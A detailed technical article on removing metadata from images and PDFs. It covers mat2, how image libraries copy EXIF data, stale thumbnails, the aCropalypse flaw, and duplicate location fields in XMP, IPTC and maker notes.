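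Both modes run other programs on files that may come from strangers. Earlier versions of mat2 could isolate these programs with a Linux sandbox called bubblewrap, but Voisin removed it in *mat2 0.14.0*. He said it had caused many problems and added little security beyond limiting possible command injection in ExifTool, where a hostile file or file name makes the program run an attacker's commands. mat2 is not designed to withstand files crafted specifically to bypass it. An agent that cleans attachments from unknown senders should run mat2 in an isolated environment.

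### How the first MAT failed on PDFs

mat2 turns each page of a PDF into a picture, a drastic step that goes back to a failure of its predecessor. Voisin began the first Metadata Anonymisation Toolkit, MAT, as an undergraduate in the 2011 Google Summer of Code, in which Google pays students to work on open-source software. Voisin, Guyeux and Bahi (2012), in *The Metadata Anonymization Toolkit*, explain its policy. MAT removed everything that wasn't content and that it could remove, because deciding field by field what is harmful is subjective and, across many formats, impractical. If it couldn't delete a field, it set numbers to zero and text to an empty string. The authors rejected plausible fake values, since a pattern in the fakes might identify the tool or even the person who used it.

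MAT deleted metadata from photographs with ExifTool or a Python library called Hachoir, without re-encoding the images. Voisin and colleagues rated its JPEG support as only partial, because tags in Canon's own format could remain. MAT rendered only PDFs. A library called Poppler read each page, Cairo drew it onto a new PDF page, and another tool removed the metadata this added. Links and videos stopped working, but the text stayed selectable. Voisin and colleagues compared the method to printing, and their table of formats lists "None" for the metadata remaining in a PDF.

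That entry was wrong. According to mat2's later notes, the method left metadata in pictures embedded in the PDF. A document could lose its author's name and still contain a photograph with GPS coordinates. The notes list the lack of a satisfying solution for PDFs among the reasons for abandoning MAT.

Rendering probably failed to remove the metadata because of how Cairo writes PDFs. To save space and avoid recompression, Cairo can store an embedded photograph's original JPEG data instead of its pixels, and Poppler supplies that data when it has it. Cairo therefore received a complete JPEG, including its EXIF block, for one part of the new page.

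mat2 prevents this by decoding the entire page. In an early version of the code, Voisin, in *Add lightweight processing for PDF*, has Poppler draw each page as a PNG image and then puts these images into a new PDF. An embedded photograph becomes part of one flat picture, and no JPEG data is left to copy. Voisin considered cleaning each embedded picture separately, but a PDF can also contain videos, scripts and further PDFs, and he judged page images the easiest and safest solution. The method has a benefit beyond metadata: if someone has hidden a name by drawing a black rectangle over it, the text under the rectangle is no longer in the file.

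The same early code kept the old MAT method as the lightweight mode for PDFs, which keeps text selectable but may leave metadata in pictures inside the document. Voisin's automated test for this mode covers only the document's own fields. It cleans a PDF whose producer field contains "pdfTeX-1.40.14" and checks that the field is gone, so the first MAT would have passed it too.

According to a comment in the code, nothing could stop Cairo from adding "created by cairo" to the PDFs it wrote. Voisin's code therefore opened the finished file with Poppler, set the creator and producer fields to empty text, and saved it again.

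### What other image libraries copy into the new file

Some image libraries remove a picture's metadata when they save it, but others keep the old GPS position in the new file. Programmers often assume that saving always removes the metadata.

Pillow, the most common image library for Python, has handled EXIF data differently depending on the file format. In an older GitHub discussion, a user complained that edits to an image's EXIF data survived when it was saved as a PNG but not as a JPEG. One of the developers confirmed that Pillow wrote EXIF data to JPEG, TIFF and WebP files only if the script passed it explicitly, but copied the original's data to PNG files by default, and proposed changing PNG to match. The PNG default was dangerous for anyone who relied on Pillow to remove locations, because the saved file could still contain them. Whether a script is affected depends on the Pillow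 version it runs with.

The discussion covers only EXIF, and a library may treat other metadata differently. Pillow's *Image file formats* lists separate options for EXIF, XMP and the colour profile in AVIF files. In imageio, a related Python library, a JPEG gets no colour profile unless the script provides one, according to *JPEG-PIL JPEG (ISO 10918)* in the version 2.4.1 manual.

Unlike Pillow, ImageGear, a commercial toolkit for document software, saves EXIF data in JPEGs by default whenever the source has it. Accusoft's *ImageGear PDF v25.1* explains that `SaveExistingEXIFMetadata` is on by default, while `SaveEXIFMetadata` is off. A programmer who reads only about the second setting will wrongly conclude that the output has no EXIF data.

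Defaults can also change with an update. libavif is the standard library for AVIF files, made by the industry group behind the format. According to AOMediaCodec's *Releases*, one version began exporting EXIF and XMP to PNG and JPEG files by default. A service that converts AVIF uploads to JPEG could therefore start publishing locations after an upgrade, without anyone editing its code. The notes exclude XMP larger than 65,502 bytes, a limit consistent with the 64-kilobyte cap on a JPEG segment.

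Other widely used tools differ just as much:

| Program or library | What a plain conversion does with the old metadata |
|---|---|
| Pillow, saving a JPEG | leaves out EXIF unless the script passes it |
| ImageGear 25.1, saving a JPEG | copies EXIF |
| libavif, AVIF to JPEG or PNG | copies EXIF and XMP in recent versions |
| ImageMagick 7 | copies EXIF, XMP, IPTC, colour profile and comments |
| ImageMagick 7 with `-strip` | removes all of these, including the colour profile |
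| libvips 8.15 | copies everything that the output format can hold |
| sharp 0.33 | removes everything and converts the colours to sRGB |
| Browser canvas | copies nothing from the source file |

ImageMagick is a command-line program that many servers use to resize uploads. `magick photo.jpg small.jpg` decodes the picture, encodes a new one, and attaches the old EXIF block to it, including the GPS position. Adding `-strip` removes the block. To keep the picture upright, `-auto-orient` has to come before `-strip`, because ImageMagick uses the Orientation tag to rotate the pixels.

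The difference between libvips and sharp is even stronger evidence against the assumption. sharp is a library for JavaScript servers that uses libvips to process images. libvips keeps metadata unless the caller limits it with the `keep` option, while sharp removes it all unless the programmer calls a function such as `keepExif` or `keepMetadata`. A team that moves its code from sharp to libvips will therefore start keeping metadata by default. sharp also drops the Orientation tag without rotating the picture, unless the script includes a rotation step first.

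A browser's canvas is an area of a web page that scripts can draw on, and web applications use it to shrink photographs before upload. This method comes closest to rebuilding a file from its pixels alone, because the script draws the photograph onto the canvas, which holds only pixels, and then exports the canvas. Current browsers turn the photograph upright as they draw it and convert its colours, by default to sRGB. Only the exported picture is protected, so a web application that shows a canvas preview but uploads the original file leaves that file's metadata intact.

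Whether re-encoding removes everything therefore depends on the program, its version and the output format. A short test is a better way to find out than reading the documentation, as ImageGear's two settings show. The tester uses ExifTool to write a recognisable value into the EXIF, XMP, IPTC and comment fields of a sample picture, sends the picture through the real process, and reads the result with ExifTool. Each output format needs its own sample, and the test needs repeating after every upgrade.

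### What re-encoding costs

JPEG compression discards detail, and a second round discards more. How much depends mainly on the quality setting. Pillow defaults to 75 on a scale from 1 to 95, while cameras and phones generally save at higher settings. mat2 uses GdkPixbuf's default and has no option to raise it. The loss is hard to see in a holiday photograph at normal size, but in a screenshot saved as a JPEG, it adds a visible grey fringe to the edges of letters.

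Rebuilding a PNG loses nothing, because its compression is lossless. For the usual opaque screenshot, the new pixels are identical to the old ones, so there is little reason to prefer deleting the metadata in place. Converting screenshots to JPEG before cleaning them loses this advantage.

Rebuilding an image can remove frames or pages without an error message. When Pillow writes an AVIF file from an image with several frames, it saves only the first unless the script sets `save_all`. mat2 probably does the same to an animated WebP, since it loads the file into a buffer for a single image, and to a multi-page TIFF. The cleaned file opens normally, so a user would notice the loss only by comparing it with the original.

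Phone photographs can also hold extra image data, such as a depth map that lets the owner change the background blur later, or brightness data for high-contrast screens. Re-encoding the main picture drops this data, which helps privacy but may make the photograph look flatter on a recent phone.

This method degrades PDFs the most. After mat2's full cleaning, readers can't select, search or copy the text, and screen readers can't read it aloud unless they can recognise text in images. Resolution also falls. Voisin's early code set the rendering scale to 2, which at the PDF standard of 72 points per inch would mean 144 pixels per inch, about half the resolution people usually choose for scanning documents. Body text stays legible at that resolution, but small print and fine lines blur. If the text has to remain usable, it is better to clean the pictures before inserting them into the PDF.

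Whether the loss of quality is acceptable depends on what the file is for. A photographer who delivers prints should delete metadata in place and check the result. For a picture in a bug report or a chat message, hardly anyone will notice the recompression, and rebuilding the file removes even tags that no removal tool recognizes.

### What the pixels themselves reveal

A re-encoded file still contains the picture, and the picture may identify the place, the person or the camera. mat2's *Threat Model* opens with a list of things the program does not handle:

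- the content of a file, in substance or form
- watermarks
- steganography (hidden messages) and homoglyphs (look-alike characters that can mark a text)
- stylometry, which identifies authors by their writing style
- non-standard metadata
- file-system metadata, such as names and dates

The entry on non-standard metadata is too pessimistic about photographs. Under the same document's requirements, mat2 "should" also handle unknown fields, such as manufacturers' extensions to open formats. It does so for JPEG and PNG because it never has to recognise the fields. The warning applies fully to GIF and to everything in lightweight mode, because in both cases ExifTool has to find each block.

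The largest gap is what the picture shows. Even without street signs or other readable text, the architecture, plants, road markings and position of the sun can narrow down where someone took a photograph. People have long worked out locations from such clues, both as a hobby and professionally, and AI models that accept images can now do it too. A photograph from a kitchen window may therefore reveal an address even after all the metadata is gone. Cropping or covering the view helps, but it has to happen before the re-encoding so that the encoder never receives those pixels.

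The camera can also leave a trace, because no two pixels on its sensor respond to light in exactly the same way. If the true brightness at some point is *L*, the sensor records roughly *L*(1 + *k*), where *k* is a small deviation that belongs to that pixel and changes little over the years. With a *k* of 0.01, a brightness of 200 becomes 202, a difference nobody can see in a picture. But an investigator who has several dozen photographs from one camera can filter out the scenes and average what remains to map *k* across the whole sensor. Comparing this map with the noise in an anonymous photograph then shows whether the same camera probably took it.

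Re-encoding doesn't remove this pattern, since it is part of the pixel values. Strong compression, heavy shrinking and the processing that modern phones apply when merging several exposures all weaken it, but none is a dependable defence. In 2012, Voisin and colleagues listed removing the sensor's "bullet scratch", as forensic specialists call it, among possible future improvements. Removing it is not a goal in the current threat model. The practical danger is limited to people who have also published pictures from the same camera under their own name, or whose camera an investigator can seize. A journalist's source may well be in that position. Screenshots don't carry the pattern because they involve no sensor.

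Voisin and colleagues also claimed that more and more cameras embed a deliberate mark in every picture to identify the brand and model. They cite two patents for this, but a patent for such a camera doesn't show that people were buying it.

Deliberate marks are a concern when the sender of a file wants to trace it. Voisin and colleagues distinguish fragile marks, which break at the slightest change and so can prove that a file is unaltered, from robust marks, which survive resizing and conversion to another format. Re-encoding a picture destroys a fragile mark but leaves a robust one readable, which is why some AI companies use robust watermarks to label generated images. According to the paper, removing a robust mark when only one copy of the file is available was an open problem in 2012.

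mat2's threat model ranks adversaries by how much control they had over the file. The weakest merely obtains a file that someone else made in a standard format, and against this adversary mat2 has to remove all metadata. A stronger one made the document for a known group of people. The strongest made it for one particular user. Suppose a company sends the same chart to twenty employees and shifts a few pixels differently in each copy. If one of them cleans the chart with mat2 and leaks it, the company can compare the pixels with its twenty versions and find the source. mat2 states openly that it can't in general defend against this. Redrawing the chart from its numbers would be safer, provided that the numbers are the same in every copy.

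A thoroughly cleaned file may also attract attention. Phone photographs normally have an EXIF block, and one without any could suggest to an investigator that somebody used mat2, a possibility that is accepted in the threat model. Voisin and colleagues argued that missing metadata reveals less than the metadata would have. Many websites remove metadata at upload, so a JPEG without it is not unusual online. It would stand out more in a folder of originals that a person claims to have copied straight from a camera.

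## Thumbnails, previews and leftover bytes that keep the original picture

Cropping out or blurring a face changes the main picture in a file, but the file may contain other copies of the same scene. Cameras add a small thumbnail and sometimes a large preview, and some phones add a few seconds of video. If the editing program doesn't update or delete these copies, they still show the face. In 2023, researchers found that screenshot editors from Google and Microsoft had been leaving part of the original picture's data at the end of the cropped file.

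### The thumbnail in the second EXIF directory

A thumbnail lets a camera show pictures quickly on its small screen without decoding each one in full. It belongs to the second directory of the EXIF block, which ExifTool calls IFD1. Two entries in that directory give the thumbnail's offset and its length in bytes. In a sample file that Voisin and colleagues examined, the offset is 332 and the length is 7,172 bytes. The thumbnail is usually a complete JPEG with its own start and end markers, and by convention it measures 160 by 120 pixels. It can't be much larger because it has to fit into a 64-kilobyte segment with the rest of the EXIF data.

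Suppose a photograph of two people measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, and the face of the person on the right is 600 pixels wide. The owner crops that person out by removing the rightmost 1,200 columns, but the editing program keeps the old thumbnail. The thumbnail is 160 pixels wide, 1/25 the width of the original, so it still contains the person's face at a width of 24 pixels.

A face that size is about as large as a small icon on a computer screen. A stranger could hardly identify the person from it, but a friend or colleague might, with the help of hair, clothes and posture. Letters 50 pixels high in the photograph shrink to two pixels, which is too small to read. A stale thumbnail is therefore more likely to reveal who was present, or what they were wearing, than the number on a bank card.

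A thumbnail goes stale when an editor copies the old EXIF block into the new file, usually to preserve the date and camera settings, without replacing the thumbnail inside it. In *JPEG EXIF information disclosure* (2005), RedTeam Pentesting, a security group at RWTH Aachen University, traces this to the EXIF standard's advice that programs should leave alone what they don't understand. The group says editors should either update the thumbnail or remove it.

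The best-known case happened in July 2003. Cat Schwartz, a presenter on the American technology channel TechTV, had cropped photographs of herself in Photoshop and put them on her blog. The thumbnails embedded in at least two of the files still showed the uncropped pictures, in which she was topless. Visitors noticed when they downloaded the files and opened them in image browsers, which often display the embedded thumbnail instead of making a new one. Schwartz could replace the pictures on her site, but other people had already saved copies.

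### Murdoch and Dornseif's crawl

Maximillian Dornseif, a researcher at Aachen, heard about the case a year later and wondered whether the fault was common or limited to one program. He and Steven Murdoch of the University of Cambridge collected pictures from the web with a modified crawler and compared each thumbnail with its main picture. *Far More Than You Ever Wanted To Tell* (Murdoch and Dornseif, 2004) describes two tests, and Murdoch's program could run both on a picture in about a fiftieth of a second.

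The first test compares proportions. The program scales the main picture down until its longer side equals the thumbnail's longer side, then checks whether the shorter sides match to within one pixel. In the example above, the cropped picture of 2,800 by 3,000 pixels shrinks to 149 by 160. The thumbnail's shorter side is 120 pixels, and the 29-pixel difference makes the crop obvious. The program also tries the picture turned 90 degrees, since people often rotate photographs.

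If the owner had cropped the picture to 2,800 by 2,100 pixels, it would have kept its original proportions and passed the first test. In the second test, which is meant for such cases, the program shrinks the main picture to the size of the thumbnail, subtracts one from the other pixel by pixel, and computes the root mean square of the differences, a kind of average that gives large differences more weight.

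This works well if the whole view has changed, but less well for a small blurred face. A face 24 pixels wide and 30 high takes up 720 of the thumbnail's 19,200 pixels, or 3.75%. If blurring changes each of those pixels by 40 brightness levels out of 255 and nothing else differs, the root mean square difference is about 8. Ordinary pictures can produce differences too, because the program shrank images with a fast, crude method that makes errors at sharp edges. Murdoch and Dornseif had to discard many such false alarms by hand. They may also have missed blurred faces that stayed below their threshold.

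| Stage | Files | Share of all files |
|---|---|---|
| collected and processed | 372,105 | 100% |
| with a thumbnail | 69,603 | 18.7% |
| flagged by the program | 6,441 | 1.7% |

Of the files with a thumbnail, 9.3% were flagged. Among them, Murdoch and Dornseif found pictures from which people had cut friends, pictures in which people had hidden someone's identity, and pictures that appeared to be stolen. In some files, the thumbnail was unrelated to the main picture.

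After human screening, RedTeam Pentesting reported that about 0.1% of all images had a thumbnail that revealed more than an uninteresting difference in cropping, and about 0.001% contained something seriously harmful. If these rates come from the same 372,105 files, they correspond to roughly 370 and 4 pictures, and the second rate is very uncertain because it is based on so few. It also depends on someone's judgment of what counts as harmful.

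The low rate is also a poor measure of the danger to a person who is hiding something, because the crawl counted all pictures and most pictures on the web have no secret to reveal. The share of deliberately cropped or blurred photographs with a stale thumbnail would be more useful, but the crawl couldn't measure it because a picture with an updated thumbnail, or none, shows no sign of the edit. The figures are also more than twenty years old, and editing programs and upload services have both changed since.

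### Larger previews and motion photos

A thumbnail is too coarse for a modern camera screen, so many cameras also store a larger preview, which often doesn't fit into a JPEG segment. The Multi-Picture Format, another CIPA standard, therefore puts only an index in the APP2 segment and stores the additional pictures after the main picture's end marker, in a trailer. ExifTool's *MPF Tags* also lists fields for panoramas and for the distance and angle between viewpoints, as in 3D photography. In a 3D photograph, the trailer can hold a second full-size picture.

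The additional resolution makes a stale copy much more revealing. The same face, 600 pixels wide in the original, would have these widths:

| Copy | Size of the copy | Width of the face |
|---|---|---|
| EXIF thumbnail | 160 × 120 | 24 pixels |
| small preview | 640 × 480 | 96 pixels |
| preview for a full-HD screen | 1,440 × 1,080 | 216 pixels |
| second full-size picture | 4,000 × 3,000 | 600 pixels |

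Most people would recognise someone they know in a 96-pixel image. A 216-pixel image has plenty of detail for a face-recognition program to use, and large lettering in the background becomes legible.

Previews become outdated less often than thumbnails. An editor that decodes and re-saves a photograph doesn't need to write a trailer unless it supports the format, and then it can make a new preview. The risk comes from programs that replace the main picture but copy the data around it, including the old preview.

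Photoshop stores a separate thumbnail in its own data block in the APP13 segment, next to the IPTC fields. The sample file from Voisin and colleagues had one thumbnail there and one in EXIF, each 7,172 bytes long, so Photoshop had probably stored the same image twice. If another program later crops the picture and updates only the EXIF thumbnail, the Photoshop copy still shows the earlier version. Voisin and colleagues also point out that a thumbnail can contain metadata of its own.

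When someone takes a motion photo, the phone also saves a few seconds of video, often with sound, and appends it to the JPEG as a trailer. The video may show a person who had left the frame by the time the photo was taken, or record a name that somebody called out. This can leak information even if the picture was never edited. ExifTool recognises trailers from Samsung, Google, Vivo and OnePlus, among others.

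In Google's format, an XMP entry identifies the file as a motion photo and gives the size of the video, so a gallery app can find the video by counting back from the end of the file. If someone deletes only the XMP, the app no longer finds the video and shows an ordinary photo. The video remains in the file, and a program that searches for the start of an MP4 can extract it. A large file is a clue that the video is still there, since it often adds several megabytes.

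An empty list from ExifTool's `-trailer:all` option doesn't prove that a file has no trailer. In the forum thread *Exiftool and effect of jpegtran optimization* (2025), a user called yegiv had photographs with a second JPEG at the end, but the option listed nothing because ExifTool didn't extract any tags from that trailer at the time. Version 13.13 extracts some. The second JPEG looked to Harvey like HDR data for high-contrast screens, which is often a greyscale map that shows the outlines of the scene.

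### aCropalypse

Cameras add thumbnails and previews on purpose, but programs can also leave old image data in a file by accident. Simon Aarons and David Buchanan made one such fault public in March 2023 under the name aCropalypse. When a program saves a smaller file over a larger one, it normally truncates the old file first, cutting its length to zero. If it skips this step, the new data replaces only the beginning of the old file, and the rest remains. Image viewers stop at the first end marker, so the picture looks properly cropped.

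*How to avoid the aCropalypse* (2023), by the security company Trail of Bits, examines one affected screenshot. The file was 1,044,358 bytes long, but the cropped picture ended after 697,120 bytes. The remaining 347,238 bytes, a third of the file, came from the original screenshot. A public recovery website could reconstruct part of the original from them.

PNG compression generally works from the top row to the bottom, so the leftover bytes hold the lower part of the original picture. Recovering it takes some effort because the compressed data refers back to earlier data that the new picture has overwritten. Buchanan found a way to recover the lower part despite this, but not the overwritten part. A tighter crop makes the new file smaller, so more of the old one survives. Someone who cut a full-page screenshot down to a single line of text might have exposed nearly all of the page.

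The first affected program was Markup, the screenshot editor on Google's Pixel phones. Kaspersky's *The secret’s out* lists the affected models as the Pixel 3 to the Pixel 7 Pro. Google's code is closed, so Buchanan worked out the cause by comparing the program before and after the fix. Daring Fireball's *‘aCropalypse’* (2023) quotes him as saying that Google had opened the file in the mode "w", for write, when it needed "wt", for write and truncate. Android once truncated files in both modes, so the code was safe until a change to the system made it leak data.

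Researchers soon found the same fault in Microsoft's screenshot tools, which share no code with Markup. *The Acropalypse vulnerability in Windows Snip and Sketch, lessons for developer-centered security* (Bentham's Gaze, 2023) explains how this could happen. It is evidently by Murdoch, since the author recalls finding the thumbnail problem in 2004. In older Windows programs, the programmer had to choose whether to overwrite a file when opening it. The newer interface gives the program a file the user has picked, with any old contents still in it, and has no option to truncate it. Yet Microsoft's documentation said "the file has no content", so a programmer who believed it would see no reason to empty the file.

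Microsoft's *CVE-2023-28303 Windows Snipping Tool Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2023) limits the problem to Snip & Sketch on Windows 10 and the Snipping Tool on Windows 11. It occurred only when a user edited a saved screenshot or another existing image and saved the result over the original file. Copying a cropped picture straight into an e-mail was safe. Because the flaw required these steps, Microsoft rated its severity as low, at 3.3 out of 10. That rating is fair as an average over all users, but Microsoft's own example is a bank statement with the account number cropped out, and it is natural to save over the original in that case.

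The resize function in Windows' Photos app may have a related fault. Stevens (2023) reproduced the Snipping Tool fault on a PNG in *Windows 11 Snipping Tool Privacy Bug*, and a reader commented there that resizing in Photos also left files at their old length. The smaller picture shows the same scene, so the leftover bytes would not reveal anything cropped out, but they might reveal fine print that resizing had made illegible. The report comes from one reader, who also found that cropping in Photos worked correctly.

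| Program | Affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Markup | Pixel 3 to Pixel 7 Pro | Pixel update of March 2023 |
| Snip & Sketch | Windows 10, before 10.2008.3001.0 | 10.2008.3001.0, March 2023 |
| Snipping Tool | Windows 11, before 11.2302.20.0 | 11.2302.20.0, March 2023 |

The updates stop the programs from creating new files with leftover data, but Kaspersky notes that they can't repair screenshots people have already sent or published. Some of those are years old. Whether such a screenshot leaks depends on how the receiving service processed it. A service that re-encoded every upload would have removed the leftover data, even if nobody knew it was there. Android Police warned that images sent on Discord, a chat service, before mid-January 2023 could be at risk. If a screenshot went out unchanged, its owner can only replace or delete the published file and hope that nobody kept a copy.

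### Finding leftover data in a file

A check for leftover data has to read the file's structure. Cloudflare (2023), which delivers images for other websites, considered checking whether each file ended with a correct end marker. An affected file passes this test because its last bytes are the end of the old picture, including that picture's end marker.

Counting end markers is unreliable too. Another reader of Stevens's post suggested listing every JPEG with two or more. This works for simple screenshots, but it would also flag most photographs straight from a camera, which normally have one marker for the main picture and another for the EXIF thumbnail. Cloudflare also rejected counting, because the same bytes can occur inside a block of other data.

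Cloudflare checks a PNG by reading it chunk by chunk to the end chunk, IEND, and seeing whether any bytes remain. For a JPEG, it has the decoder read up to the end marker and checks whether any input is left. A checker for an agent's outgoing files could do the same. It would also flag motion photos and Multi-Picture previews, so a positive result means only that the file has a trailer, and someone still has to find out what is in it.

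The simplest way to check any embedded copy is to look at it. `exiftool -b -ThumbnailImage photo.jpg > thumb.jpg` saves the EXIF thumbnail as a separate file, and `-PreviewImage` does the same for a preview. ExifTool also uses the name `PreviewImage` for the first large Multi-Picture thumbnail. An agent with a vision model can compare the extracted images with the main picture, which it can't do from a list of tags.

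### Which methods remove the copies

The answers below assume a JPEG, except for the last row, and an encoder that receives only the pixels.

| Copy | `exiftool -all=` | `exiftool -gps:all=` | Re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXIF thumbnail | removes it | keeps it | removes it |
| Photoshop thumbnail | removes it | keeps it | removes it |
| Multi-Picture preview | should remove it; add `-trailer:all=` | keeps it | removes it |
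| motion-photo video | should remove it; add `-trailer:all=` | keeps it | removes it |
| aCropalypse data in a PNG | uncertain | keeps it | removes it |

Deleting the whole EXIF block also removes the thumbnail stored in it. But ExifTool treats the GPS directory and IFD1, which holds the thumbnail, as separate groups, so deleting only the GPS group leaves the thumbnail in the file. If a newspaper crops a witness out of a photo and then removes only the location, to keep the photographer's credit, the published file's thumbnail may still show the witness's face.

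The Photoshop thumbnail is stored outside EXIF, so `-EXIF:all=` doesn't remove it. Deleting the Photoshop group also removes the IPTC fields, but deleting only the IPTC fields leaves the Photoshop group in place. `-all=` removes both.

It is less certain that `-all=` removes trailers. It should, because ExifTool can delete them as a group called Trailer, but the documentation doesn't state this outright. According to ExifTool's page on the Multi-Picture Format, anyone who deletes the index with `-MPF:all=` should also delete the trailer with `-trailer:all=`. Adding `-trailer:all=` to a full deletion does no harm and ensures that the trailer is removed.

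Two users learned on ExifTool's forum that deleting a single tag isn't enough. In *Unable to extract/delete JPEG preview image*, Tobias used `-previewimage=` to try to remove the preview from a Sony SLT-A55 picture, but ExifTool still reported a preview of 414,410 bytes in the new file, almost 58 times the size of the thumbnails described above. In *Extracting and removing Motion Photos from a Samsung jpg*, exiflover (2019) wanted to remove the video but keep the still picture and its EXIF data. `-EmbeddedVideoFile=` produced only a warning that ExifTool can't write this tag. Harvey recommended `-trailer:all=` to both users. The Sony case also shows that ExifTool can copy the old trailer into a new file, as it would if a user deleted only the GPS data.

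Deleting only the GPS data normally changes nothing in a screenshot with aCropalypse data, because it has no GPS position. It is also better not to rely on ExifTool's `-all=`, since the tool's instructions for the Trailer group concern JPEGs. Re-encoding is the obvious choice because it is lossless for a PNG.

Trail of Bits tested this by reading the affected screenshot with libpng, the standard PNG library, and writing it out again, which reduced it from 1,044,358 to 697,182 bytes. Better compression could also have explained the smaller file, so the company cut the original off after byte 697,120 and processed the shortened file the same way. The two results were identical, so libpng had used nothing after that point. The recovery website could no longer restore anything from the shortened file.

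Re-encoding protects a picture only if it happens. Cloudflare found that its image service could send the original file instead if the original suited the request and the re-encoded version would have been larger. This was unlikely for an affected screenshot, because the leftover data makes the original bigger, but Cloudflare couldn't rule it out. It now refuses to pass through any PNG or JPEG with trailing data. Betts reports in *Filter PNGs for Acropalypse using Compute@Edge* that Fastly, a competitor, confirmed that its image optimiser removes trailing data, but not all of Fastly's customers use the optimiser.

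Re-encoding can also carry over the old thumbnail if the program copies the old EXIF block. An agent that crops a photograph with ImageMagick and leaves out `-strip` can produce the same kind of file that Schwartz published, with a cropped picture and an uncropped thumbnail. Metadata has to be removed after cropping, whichever program is used, and any check should run on the exact file to be shared.

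## Location and identity stored again in XMP, IPTC and maker notes

The Photo Booth keyword described earlier survived deletion because XMP held a second copy. A location or an owner's name can survive the same way, and is often stored in more than two places. Editing, captioning and cataloguing programs add most of the duplicates, so a picture straight from a phone usually has few, while a press photograph may contain the photographer's name four or five times.

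### One photograph after a GPS-only deletion

Suppose a press photographer takes a portrait of a witness outside the witness's home and captions it on her laptop. The newspaper wants to keep the photographer's credit but hide the location. An editor, or an agent told to "remove the location", runs `exiftool -gps:all= photo.jpg`. The table shows where such a file can store four facts. The command deletes only the entries in the second column.

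| Fact | EXIF GPS directory (deleted) | Rest of EXIF (stays) | XMP (stays) | IPTC (stays) | Maker note (stays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | GPSLatitude, GPSLongitude | none | GPSLatitude, GPSLongitude, City, Location | City, Sub-location | Nikon: LocationInfo |
| Capture time | GPSDateStamp, GPSTimeStamp | DateTimeOriginal | DateTimeOriginal, DateCreated | DateCreated, TimeCreated | Nikon: WorldTime (time zone) |
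| Owner's name | none | Artist, CameraOwnerName | Creator | By-line | Canon: OwnerName |
| Camera's serial number | none | BodySerialNumber | SerialNumber | none | Canon, Nikon: SerialNumber |

No single camera and program would fill every cell, and programs differ in which duplicates they write. Photini, a free metadata editor, reads GPS coordinates from XMP but writes them there only if the file format doesn't support EXIF, according to Photini's *Tag reference*. JPEG supports EXIF, so a JPEG edited only in Photini may have no second set of coordinates.

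The name of ExifTool's `-gps:all=` command is easy to misunderstand. In *Remove all GPS data from mov file*, Florisz (2021) expected it to clear every position from an iPhone video, but it changed nothing. StarGeek explained that the command covers only the GPS group inside the EXIF block, not GPS tags in XMP. He suggested `-GPS*=`, which deletes every tag ExifTool can edit whose name begins with "GPS".

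The wildcard `-GPS*=` would remove the XMP coordinates from the witness's portrait, but it matches only tags whose names start with "GPS". ExifTool's *Google Tags* lists two XMP fields it misses, EarthPosLatitude and EarthPosLongitude, which belong to Google's format for photographs with depth information. The wildcard also misses places written in words. Jobo, which sold a GPS unit for cameras, lists the fields its software fills in. Besides the coordinates, they include the city, state, country and a more exact "sub-location", each stored in both IPTC and XMP. The list also includes keywords and the caption. Newer XMP fields record where the photographer stood (LocationCreated) separately from the place in the picture (LocationShown), and for the witness's portrait both would name the same street.

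Deleting only the latitude and longitude from the GPS directory leaves GPSTimeStamp, which is a clue to where the photo was taken. GPSTimeStamp is in UTC, while DateTimeOriginal is normally in local time. If GPSTimeStamp is 12:20 and DateTimeOriginal is 14:20 on a day in July, the camera's clock was two hours ahead of UTC, which fits a band of countries from Norway to South Africa. The offset can contradict someone's claim to have been in New York, though it can't identify an exact address.

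When several tags have the same name, ExifTool prints only one of them by default. An editor who sees one GPSLatitude before deleting the GPS group may still see one afterwards, now from XMP, and conclude that the command failed. If she checks only the GPS group, she sees nothing and wrongly concludes that the file is clean. ExifTool's FAQ recommends `exiftool -a -G1 -s photo.jpg`, which prints every copy and the group it belongs to.

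### Edit history, identifiers and faces in XMP

XMP also holds facts that EXIF has no field for. Photoshop and similar programs can keep a history in it, with an entry for each time someone created, converted or saved the file. An entry typically gives the action, the time and time zone, and the name and version of the software, often including the operating system. Even if the owner has deleted the capture date, the file may still show that somebody saved it on a Mac at 23:40 on a Sunday.

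Each entry can also contain an identifier, and XMP has several for the whole file. InstanceID changes with every save. DocumentID stays the same across versions of one document, and OriginalDocumentID carries over to files derived from it. Suppose a photographer exports two crops of one picture, publishes the first under her name and sends the second to a newspaper anonymously. If both exports keep the same OriginalDocumentID, anyone with both files can link them, even if the crops show different parts of the scene. The identifier is a long, random-looking string without a name, place or date, so someone checking the tags for private information would probably overlook it.

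Photoshop uses another list, DocumentAncestors, to record the identifiers of documents whose contents someone copied into the current one. A collage's metadata can therefore refer to source files that its author never meant to mention.

Photo-management programs use XMP to record who is in a picture. The usual format, from an industry consortium called the Metadata Working Group, stores each person's name with a rectangle marking their face. The coordinates are fractions of the picture's width and height, so a face 600 pixels wide in a 4,000-pixel-wide photograph has a width of 0.15. Microsoft has its own format for this. If someone blurs the face but keeps the XMP, the file still contains the person's name and the position of their face. Deleting the GPS data, or even the whole EXIF block, doesn't remove these names.

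A list of XMP fields to delete can't be complete, because any program may define new ones. Each set of fields has a namespace, a prefix that distinguishes one company's "Location" from another's. Some namespaces have no fixed list of fields, so ExifTool extracts XMP properties even if they aren't in its tables. Some fields also hold the same text in several languages, so deleting `XMP-dc:Description-fr` removes a French caption but leaves the English one.

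### XMP outside the main segment

Many programs avoid writing to camera RAW files and save changes in a sidecar, a small XMP file stored beside the photograph (`DSC_0412.xmp` for `DSC_0412.NEF`, for example). The sidecar can hold the coordinates, the lens's serial number and the editing settings. ExifTool's list of tags includes the position of each crop edge. In the earlier example, where the owner cut off the rightmost 1,200 of 4,000 columns, CropRight would be 0.7, so a reader could tell that 30% of the width is missing.

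Removing metadata from a photograph doesn't remove it from the photograph's `.xmp` sidecar file. An agent that uploads a folder of exported JPEGs should leave out all `.xmp` files, since nobody needs them to view the pictures.

A JPEG segment holds at most 64 kilobytes, so Adobe's rules let a program split a large XMP block, keeping the main part in one APP1 segment and moving the rest into further APP1 segments, called extended XMP. Google's XMP tags include one for sound, AudioData. Sound must be encoded as text to go into XML, and the usual encoding, base64, turns every three bytes into four characters. A 90,000-byte clip therefore becomes 120,000 characters, which need two extra segments.

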